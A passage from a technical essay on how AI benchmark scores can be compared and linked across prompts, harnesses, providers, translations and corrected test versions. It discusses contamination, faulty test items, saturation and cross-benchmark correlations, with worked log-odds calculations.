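The error is larger in the other direction. An analyst who knew only Falcon's Harness score and used the LLaMA models as the bridge would convert 52.7% to about 71% on the original version, where Falcon scored 55.8%. Dorans and Holland measure this failure of population invariance across groups of pupils, whereas here the groups are models from different developers. Hugging Face dealt with the problem by moving the leaderboard to a revised Harness that matched the original program.

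### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. A rigid scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it in an unexpected way, and a new prompt can change the phrasing without changing the answer. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the first model's answer matched it.

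Using the judge made scores much less dependent on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation over 12 prompts. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) For the four open-source models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

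This is a serious objection to the 2023 evidence. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, a method Hua and colleagues found unstable on multiple-choice tests. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, also support the objection. The scoring program there could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with or without the judge.

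But on the multiple-choice tests, the experiment changes both the answer format and the marking. The usual method reads the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, whereas the judge marks an answer the model has written out. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model write, and the comparison cannot separate that from the effect of better marking.

The judge also left some instability. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the rank correlation for the four open-source models from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three proprietary models, which probably widened the range of ability and made the ranking easier to reproduce. Frontier models are often close in ability, so 0.50 may be the better guide for them.

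Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 prompts. Across the benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every prompt, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Gemma-2 is a small model that may often have been guessing on such hard questions, and a guess can easily change with the prompt. Rigid answer matching cannot explain the changes in verdict, because people did the marking, and random sampling is an unlikely cause, because the model always chose the most probable next token.

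A model's average score can stay steady while its individual answers change, if roughly equal numbers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for links based on whole-benchmark scores and weaker for methods that compare single questions, such as the Mantel–Haenszel procedure.

The wording of a judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items with two wordings of the same instruction. They ran each wording twice to measure how often a judge disagrees with itself when nothing changes, and counted only the disagreement beyond that. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the paper's threshold for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1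 to 5.

Most of these tasks require more of a judge than comparing an answer with a correct one, so Hua and colleagues' judges were probably more consistent. The coherence ratings are more similar to K-Bench's scoring out of 10. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led GPT-4o-mini to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10, but ten questions are too few to estimate the rate of agreement reliably.

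*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. For linking, a benchmark with a rewritten judge prompt is therefore a new version of the test, even if every question is the same.

### Scaffolds

Scaffolds have larger effects on current models than prompts do. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. According to The Decoder, scores in Epoch's chart of three scaffolds range from about 55% to 72%. Epoch says scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If so, a scaffold correction based on GPT-5 alone would misplace Kimi K2 Thinking on the capability scale.

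According to Epoch, a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Adapting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

The computer environment the scaffold runs in can matter too, though usually less. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

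The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Its score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, deliberately uses the same plain harness for every developer.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

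The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI used this result to claim a lead over Anthropic's model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's claim doesn't establish that the two models' ranking changed, because Opus 5 also does better in a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

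ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on the day the model launched in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort on a non-public set of games. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI's harness did for Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
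|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in both effort and harness. Changing only the harness changes the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The Provider Adapter scores are saturated, so they are of almost no use for measuring the effect of effort, which is large in the standard harness.

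The harness raised Astra's score more than Sol's. Sol gained 25 points (1.4 in log-odds), while Astra at maximum effort gained 35.9 points (3.7 in log-odds). The comparison is rough, because the two results come from different sets of games and different testers, and log-odds are unreliable near 100%. Even so, subtracting Sol's log-odds gain from Astra's 98.6% would leave about 95%, far above the 62.7% that Astra scored in the standard harness.

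Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so it still leads, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates its lead.

The harness can also change a threshold date. In the standard harness, Astra scores above 50% on ARC-AGI-3, and Sol and Opus 5 score below it. If Nvidia's harness counts, Opus 5 had already passed 50%. According to ARC Prize, the two kinds of harness measure different things: how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. A date for "50% on ARC-AGI-3" therefore has to specify the kind of harness. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both, so anyone who pools its scores needs to record the harness along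 with the model.

### Providers

Several companies may host the same open model, and a tester can send the same questions to each. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond for several models, averaging four runs per provider, and found that scores varied by provider for every model. The Decoder reads Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6 as showing scores from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers.

Most of the causes Epoch lists are unrelated to the model's ability. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off early, sometimes because they allowed fewer tokens than advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

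Epoch's rules make the spread larger than it would be in a careful evaluation, because Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. For its public benchmark results, Epoch normally repeats runs until no errors remain.

Failed requests lower a stronger model's log-odds more than a weaker model's. If a provider fails on half of all questions, a model that would score 80% gets 40%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds, while a model that would score 40% gets 20%, a fall of 0.98. No model can score above 50%. Such failures therefore compress the scale at the top, where the newest models are.

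They also affect new models more often. Epoch found that providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that bugs tend to disappear in the weeks after a release. If testers evaluate a new open model only right after its release, they may place it too low on the scale and date a threshold crossing too late.

The interface a tester uses to call a model can change its score, even when the provider is the same. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both developers have an interest in customers using the interfaces they report on. Epoch found that developers' reported scores match independent runs on GPQA Diamond, where fewer things can go wrong.

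### The same questions in other languages

Translation changes the test more than a new prompt layout does, and it shows how individual questions can be affected. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 models on the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. They fitted item response models separately for each language and compared the results.

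Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language ranks the questions identically, was 0.54 for difficulty on the mathematics problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the six subject areas of MMLU. The slopes in the two-parameter model agreed less, with a W of 0.19 on the mathematics problems and between 0.13 and 0.32 on MMLU. Random rankings would average 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven, so in some subjects the slopes agreed no better than chance.

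Dhar and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning, comparing language versions instead of groups of test takers. They put the separately estimated difficulties on one scale by using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors. They then calculated how much harder or easier each remaining question was in other languages than in English. They also corrected for the number of tests, since with so many questions, some would appear to shift by chance.

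On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions shifted significantly. The average shift in log-odds was 1.14 for the mathematics problems and 1.50 for MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics problems (63%).

These percentages leave out the anchors, which the researchers picked for their stability. If none of the anchors shifted, the percentages across all questions are about 36% and 24%. Even so, a link between two language versions could easily be wrong if it relied on a few arbitrarily chosen shared questions.

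The ranking of models was more stable. Dhar and colleagues chose half the questions by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another. For models left out of the fit, the rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 on the mathematics problems and 0.88 on MMLU. Choosing questions by slope as well as difficulty lowered the MMLU correlation to 0.78. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so translation may affect frontier models less.

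### From points to months

To convert a setup effect into time, an analyst needs the benchmark's slope and the rate at which the frontier advances. Epoch AI estimates benchmark slopes on the ECI along with the models' capabilities. It gives a slope of 0.21 for the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

A scaffold that raises a model's score from 55% to 70%, about as large an effect as Epoch found for Kimi K2 Thinking, raises the log-odds from 0.20 to 0.85, a difference of 0.65. Dividing by the benchmark's slope gives 3.1 ECI points on the steep benchmark (slope 0.21) and 8.1 on the shallow one (slope 0.08). Epoch puts the frontier's recent progress at about 14 ECI points a year, so the same gain in score equals under three months of progress on the steep benchmark and about seven months on the shallow one.

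The table applies the same calculation to other setup effects. The slopes are only illustrations, because each benchmark has its own.

| Change of setup | Scores | Change in log-odds | Months at slope 0.21 | Months at slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature, gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond (not significant) | 74% to 80% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Scaffold, illustrative model | 55% to 70% | 0.65 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
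| Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% to 38.3% | 1.40 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Provider, GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | 40% to 80% | 1.79 | 7.3 | 19.2 |

On a log-odds scale, a small change in a score near 0% can count as much as a large change near 50%. After Astra's launch, OpenAI revised Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to The Next Web, the higher figure came from a reasoning level that was not on sale. The revision added 6 percentage points, or 0.80 in log-odds, which is a larger log-odds increase than going from 55% to 70%.

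All these figures assume that one benchmark alone placed the model. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so other results dilute an error in one of them. In a simple least-squares fit to the log-odds, with equally noisy benchmarks of known slope and difficulty, an error of Δ on benchmark i moves the model by

a_i Δ / (a_1² + a_2² + … + a_n²),

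where the a's are the slopes. With four benchmarks of equal slope, the error shrinks to a quarter. The scaffold effect then amounts to about three weeks at slope 0.21 and just under two months at 0.08.

When benchmarks have different slopes, an error on the steeper one moves the model further, because the fit relies more heavily on that benchmark. If two benchmarks with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 together place a model, an error of 0.65 on the steep one moves the model by 2.7 ECI points, while the same error on the shallow one moves it by 1.0.

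Other results can dilute a faulty one only if they are sound themselves. A provider that cuts off long answers can lower a model's score on every benchmark that needs them, and errors in the same direction don't average out. Repeating one of these benchmarks through another provider could reveal the problem, but running more benchmarks through the same provider would not.

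## Whether an old task measures the same thing in a newer model

Even if a tester runs every model with the same prompt, scaffold and provider, the scores may not be comparable across generations, because developers train their models differently. If an old task is easier for newer models for reasons other than ability, as the acid-rain question was for pupils, an analyst who uses it as an anchor with fixed difficulty will overestimate those models' ability.

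Suppose an anchor task has difficulty 0 for older models but is 0.8 easier for newer ones, which have practised similar tasks. If the difficulty were still 0, a newer model with an ability of 1 would succeed 73% of the time. It succeeds 86% of the time, so the analyst places it at 1.8. If the frontier gains one unit a year, the analyst will date the newer models' threshold crossings almost ten months too early. As in the chain of three models, the error also spreads to every later model that the analyst places through the newer ones.

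An old task can measure something different in a newer model if developers trained the model on the same type of task or if the model saw the actual questions in training. Errors in the questions are there from the start, but they distort the scale more as models improve, and fixing them changes the test.

### Training on the type of task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the main experiment on this question. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, short of using the test questions. For example, some developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and others choose their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

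They tested 56 open base models (models without later training to follow instructions), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Then they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

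Next, they gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from it, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. The table shows the results of this experiment and two follow-ups, in percentage points.

| Advantage | Before equal training | After equal training |
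|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over the same models without it, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| The same, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer over older models, ARC-Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer over older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The middle rows show that extra training alone can produce a gap like the one between generations, and that giving every model that training removes the gap. The last two rows show the effect of the answer format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally don't list the options in the prompt, and in that format newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options under letters, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage on the same questions. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain that.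 Without lettered options, the newer models' advantage on MMLU fell to 0.8 points.

On MMLU, older models scored at chance until they reached about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the size of Pythia 6.9B, and then improved quickly. After further training on 64,000 examples, these models began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the size of Pythia 410M. A straight line against the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before this further training and 95% after it. So the date when models suddenly appeared able to do a task can partly reflect when developers started to prepare them for its format.

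The experiment compares models at equal computation, but the leading models of each generation have used more of it, so the result does not show that progress was an illusion. The drift it found is still large enough to matter for dating. A rise of 19.1 points from 40% is 0.77 in log-odds. If a single benchmark places the model on the ECI, that equals about three months of frontier progress when the benchmark's slope is 0.21 and about eight months when it is 0.08. Adding other benchmarks of the same type would not help much, since they would drift in the same direction.

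I would trust the MMLU result more than the GSM8K result as evidence of drift.

Changing the answer format, with no training, closed the gap between older and newer models on MMLU. On GSM8K, training on the 600,000 problems may have taught older models mathematics that newer ones already knew. If so, the newer models really were better at mathematics when they were released.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 instruction and chat models and for five more benchmarks, including GPQA. None of these results cover the closed frontier models, because the method requires models that researchers can train further and whose pretraining computation they can estimate. The work also began before the current generation of reasoning models, with the first version published in July 2024, two months before o1-mini.

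Later researchers accept the problem but disagree about whether to call it cheating, which makes no difference to how much a link drifts. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) names "biased overtraining" on a task as one of two main sources of inflated scores, alongside exposure to the questions, and treats both as cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the task legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

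Checking training data for test questions does not remove this drift in what a task measures. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can catch copied questions, but the model still gets practice at the type of task being tested.

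### Exposed questions and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has both problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In each of its 500 problems, a model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's own fix. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

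They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a function name, that were not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the report, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but their review missed many flaws.

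Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the maximum is 100%. As shares of the solvable problems, the same scores would be 89.6% and 96.8%, a gain of 1.25 in log-odds. Errors of this kind make recent progress look too slow and threshold dates too late, while exposure has the opposite effect.

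Exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the bug report did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. The 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. The audit does not show that exposure explains all 31 solutions.

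To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some problems, each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure, and it has stopped reporting scores. The evidence shows that recent models were exposed to some of the problems, but it does not fully support that conclusion, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure was worth or test older models. Exposure would cause drift only if it helped newer models more than older ones, which could have been trained on the same public code.

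OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers found 249 (34.1%).

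A model could still pass many of the broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 outside the broken group, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the main fault the engineers most often chose was that the tests accept incomplete repairs. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. An analyst therefore can't correct old scores just by lowering the maximum.

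### What a correction does to the link

Keeping most of FrontierMath's questions private did not prevent errors in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark.

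Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the new version of FrontierMath but all score higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. If these figures are right, correcting the benchmark alone moves GPT-5.5 from below a 50% threshold to above it.

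Errors could explain most of that jump. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If no model could solve those 19, a model's old score would be about 62% of its new one, so 72.5% would correspond to 45%. The remaining gap of ten points is within the range of chance for tests with fewer than 50 problems. The same assumption shows why similar rankings are not enough for a link:

| Corrected score | Old score | Difference in log-odds |
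|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 55.8% | 1.96 |

The models stay in the same order, but the errors lower strong models' scores much more than weak models' scores, so no single correction works for all models. Failed provider requests have the same effect. The corrected version needs its own difficulty and slope, and models of widely different ability need scores on both versions.

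Epoch lists the old version of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark, which makes it possible to link the two versions. It has also run the new version on "a selection of notable models", according to posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The quality of the link depends on which models those are.

The errors also affect how to read older experiments. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3, the model solved 29% of the problems in a single run on average and 46% at least once, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Because 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal, much of what could look like a limit on GPT-5's ability may have come from errors in the test.

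Updating a benchmark can also make its scores less comparable if the tester reruns only some models. Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Older models kept the scores they got with the smaller budget. The smaller budget probably had little effect on those scores, because Epoch made the change after seeing newer models increasingly run out of tokens, but only a rerun could confirm this.

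### Saturation as lost information

Saturation doesn't necessarily bias a link, but it makes the link less precise. By the earlier formula for the standard error of the log-odds, a benchmark on which models score 99% needs about 25 times as many questions to place them as precisely as one on which they score 50%. When scores are that high, a few errors in the answer key can outweigh the real differences between models.

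*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether transcripts of solved problems contain information that scores no longer provide. The researchers simulated saturation with past releases. For each half-year, they defined the saturated set as the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict newer models' abilities on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of correct answers from the saturated set.

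Four protocols were compared on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, with seven or eight older models as references in each period. The errors below are averages over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| Protocol | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Simple features, such as length and style | 0.86 |
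| Text embeddings (numerical representations of a transcript) | 1.01 |
| A judge model scores one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| A judge model compares two transcripts | 0.26 |

Only the comparison of pairs was significantly better than the baseline. Its typical error was about 0.5 units on the ability scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Its advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. In coding, it also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, with the models' reasoning hidden.

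The fivefold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline assumes no progress since the previous half-year. A baseline that added the usual rate of improvement would probably be harder to beat. The study also holds each question's difficulty fixed across periods when it measures the "true" abilities used to judge the protocols. If newer models had seen or practised some of those questions, that standard would have shifted over time.

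The method was least accurate when the models changed most. In early 2025, the comparisons placed five new reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three others from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37. An analyst using this method to date a threshold would have recognised a large jump in ability late.

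### Remedies and their costs

Keeping questions private makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training, but developers can still train on the same type of task, and outsiders can't check the questions for errors. Private questions also cost more. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, as in its GDPval benchmark, but admits that this takes a lot of resources.

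When a developer has access to only some of a benchmark's questions, comparing its model's scores on those questions with its scores on the rest can test for exposure. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the old Tier 4. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 and 50% of the 20 that Epoch withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Exposure should raise scores on the problems OpenAI can access, so these results show no sign of it, but the withheld problems may be easier or have had fewer errors. Running a rival developer's model on both groups would help, because the difference in difficulty would be the same but the rival would not have had access to the 28 problems. Another check is to compare progress on benchmarks that developers report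 with progress on those they don't, as Epoch has done.

Rerunning old models is the most direct way to link a corrected test to its predecessor, but it takes computing time and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn the model. If only the grading was wrong, saved answers can be regraded instead. Epoch AI did this in January 2026 for one Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader. Another problem's statement was wrong, so Epoch AI had to rerun models on it, and reran only those that had scored above 10%.

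Equal preparation addresses differences in how much models have already trained on the task type, and the extra training takes little computation compared with pretraining. But it requires enough suitable data and access to either the model's weights or a service for training it further. Because it measures what a model can do after preparation, it may suit a forecaster comparing underlying progress, but someone dating what a released model could do also needs the score without preparation.

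Retiring an anchor benchmark stops its drift from affecting new models, but removes a connection between generations. An analyst can instead keep the old benchmark for comparing older models and estimate its difficulty separately for newer ones, but the newer models then need other benchmarks to connect them to the scale. Analysts should therefore introduce a replacement while several models still score well away from 0% and 100% on both benchmarks.

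## How far scores on different test suites agree

If two benchmarks rank the same models in the same order, an analyst has some reason to put both on one scale and to expect them to give similar threshold dates. Correlations between benchmarks, which measure this agreement, are generally high, but including both old and new models raises them considerably.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated Spearman rank correlations between 15 benchmarks in its database, with at least five models in common for each pair. This correlation is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, whatever the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories, so models that do well in mathematics usually do well in coding too. (Epoch's notes on method swap these figures,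 but its summary and newsletter both give 0.79 for the same category.)

With the minimum of five shared models, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks are less reliable than the medians.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) measures agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, both sets of competition problems, have a tau of 0.99. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, have a tau of 0.80, so they put about 90% of pairs in the same order. This agreement is weak evidence that following instructions and understanding emotions are the same ability.

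In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how far benchmark scores agree, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge. Model rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often correlated as strongly as rankings on two benchmarks with the same label.

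They found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted whether hidden answers were correct. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was much larger, 0.062, for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of not refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other.

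The scoring format also affected agreement. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted correlation more strongly than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict correlation. The sample includes refusal tests, so these figures may not hold for capability benchmarks alone. Still, two suites that both use a judge may agree partly because of the judge, and a link between them may not extend to a suite with automatic marking.

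A benchmark's name can also be a poor guide to which other benchmarks its scores will agree with. BBQ tests social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

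### Why pooling years raises the correlation

Suppose that among models of one generation, scores on two benchmarks each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which gives 0.30.

Pooling several generations raises the correlation. Each generation's general level shifts all its models' scores by the same amount on both benchmarks, and in this example the shift has a variance of 4 across generations. This raises each benchmark's variance from 1 to 5 and their covariance from 0.3 to 4.3. The pooled correlation is therefore 4.3/5, or 0.86, although the correlation within each generation is still 0.3.

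The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement within a generation.

| Correlation within a generation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

In this example, even benchmarks that tend to rank models of the same generation in opposite orders have a pooled correlation of 0.74. Correlations of 0.68 or 0.79 are therefore compatible with very little agreement among models of the same age. The example does not show that Epoch's correlations are uninformative, because the variance of 4 is invented.

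If the scores in the example follow a normal distribution, the two benchmarks rank a random pair of models from the whole pool in the same order 83% of the time. For a pair from the same generation, they agree 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When two generations differ by 4 units, twice the standard deviation of the generation effect, each benchmark ranks the newer model higher more than 99% of the time. A high pooled correlation therefore supports dating a threshold to within a generation, but not identifying which model in that generation crossed it first.

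Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own results. Its data on time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Its results for Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, cover only models released since December 2024, which other benchmarks could more easily rank differently.

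An analyst can reduce the problem by correlating scores within short release periods, or by first subtracting each period's average score. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 into 27 older and 26 newer ones, and report that their findings held in both groups. But each group still covers a range of release dates. The open models in the study also range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a wide range of sizes inflates correlations in the same way as a wide range of dates.

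When the sample is narrowed to models of similar ability, chance accounts for more of the variation in their scores, which lowers the correlation between benchmarks. A low correlation within a generation therefore doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure different things. The analyst also needs to know how much each benchmark's ranking of the models changes when the test is repeated.

### One main component and a smaller one

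The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second is the sum uncorrelated with the first that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first component accounts for most of the variation, a single number summarises the scores well.

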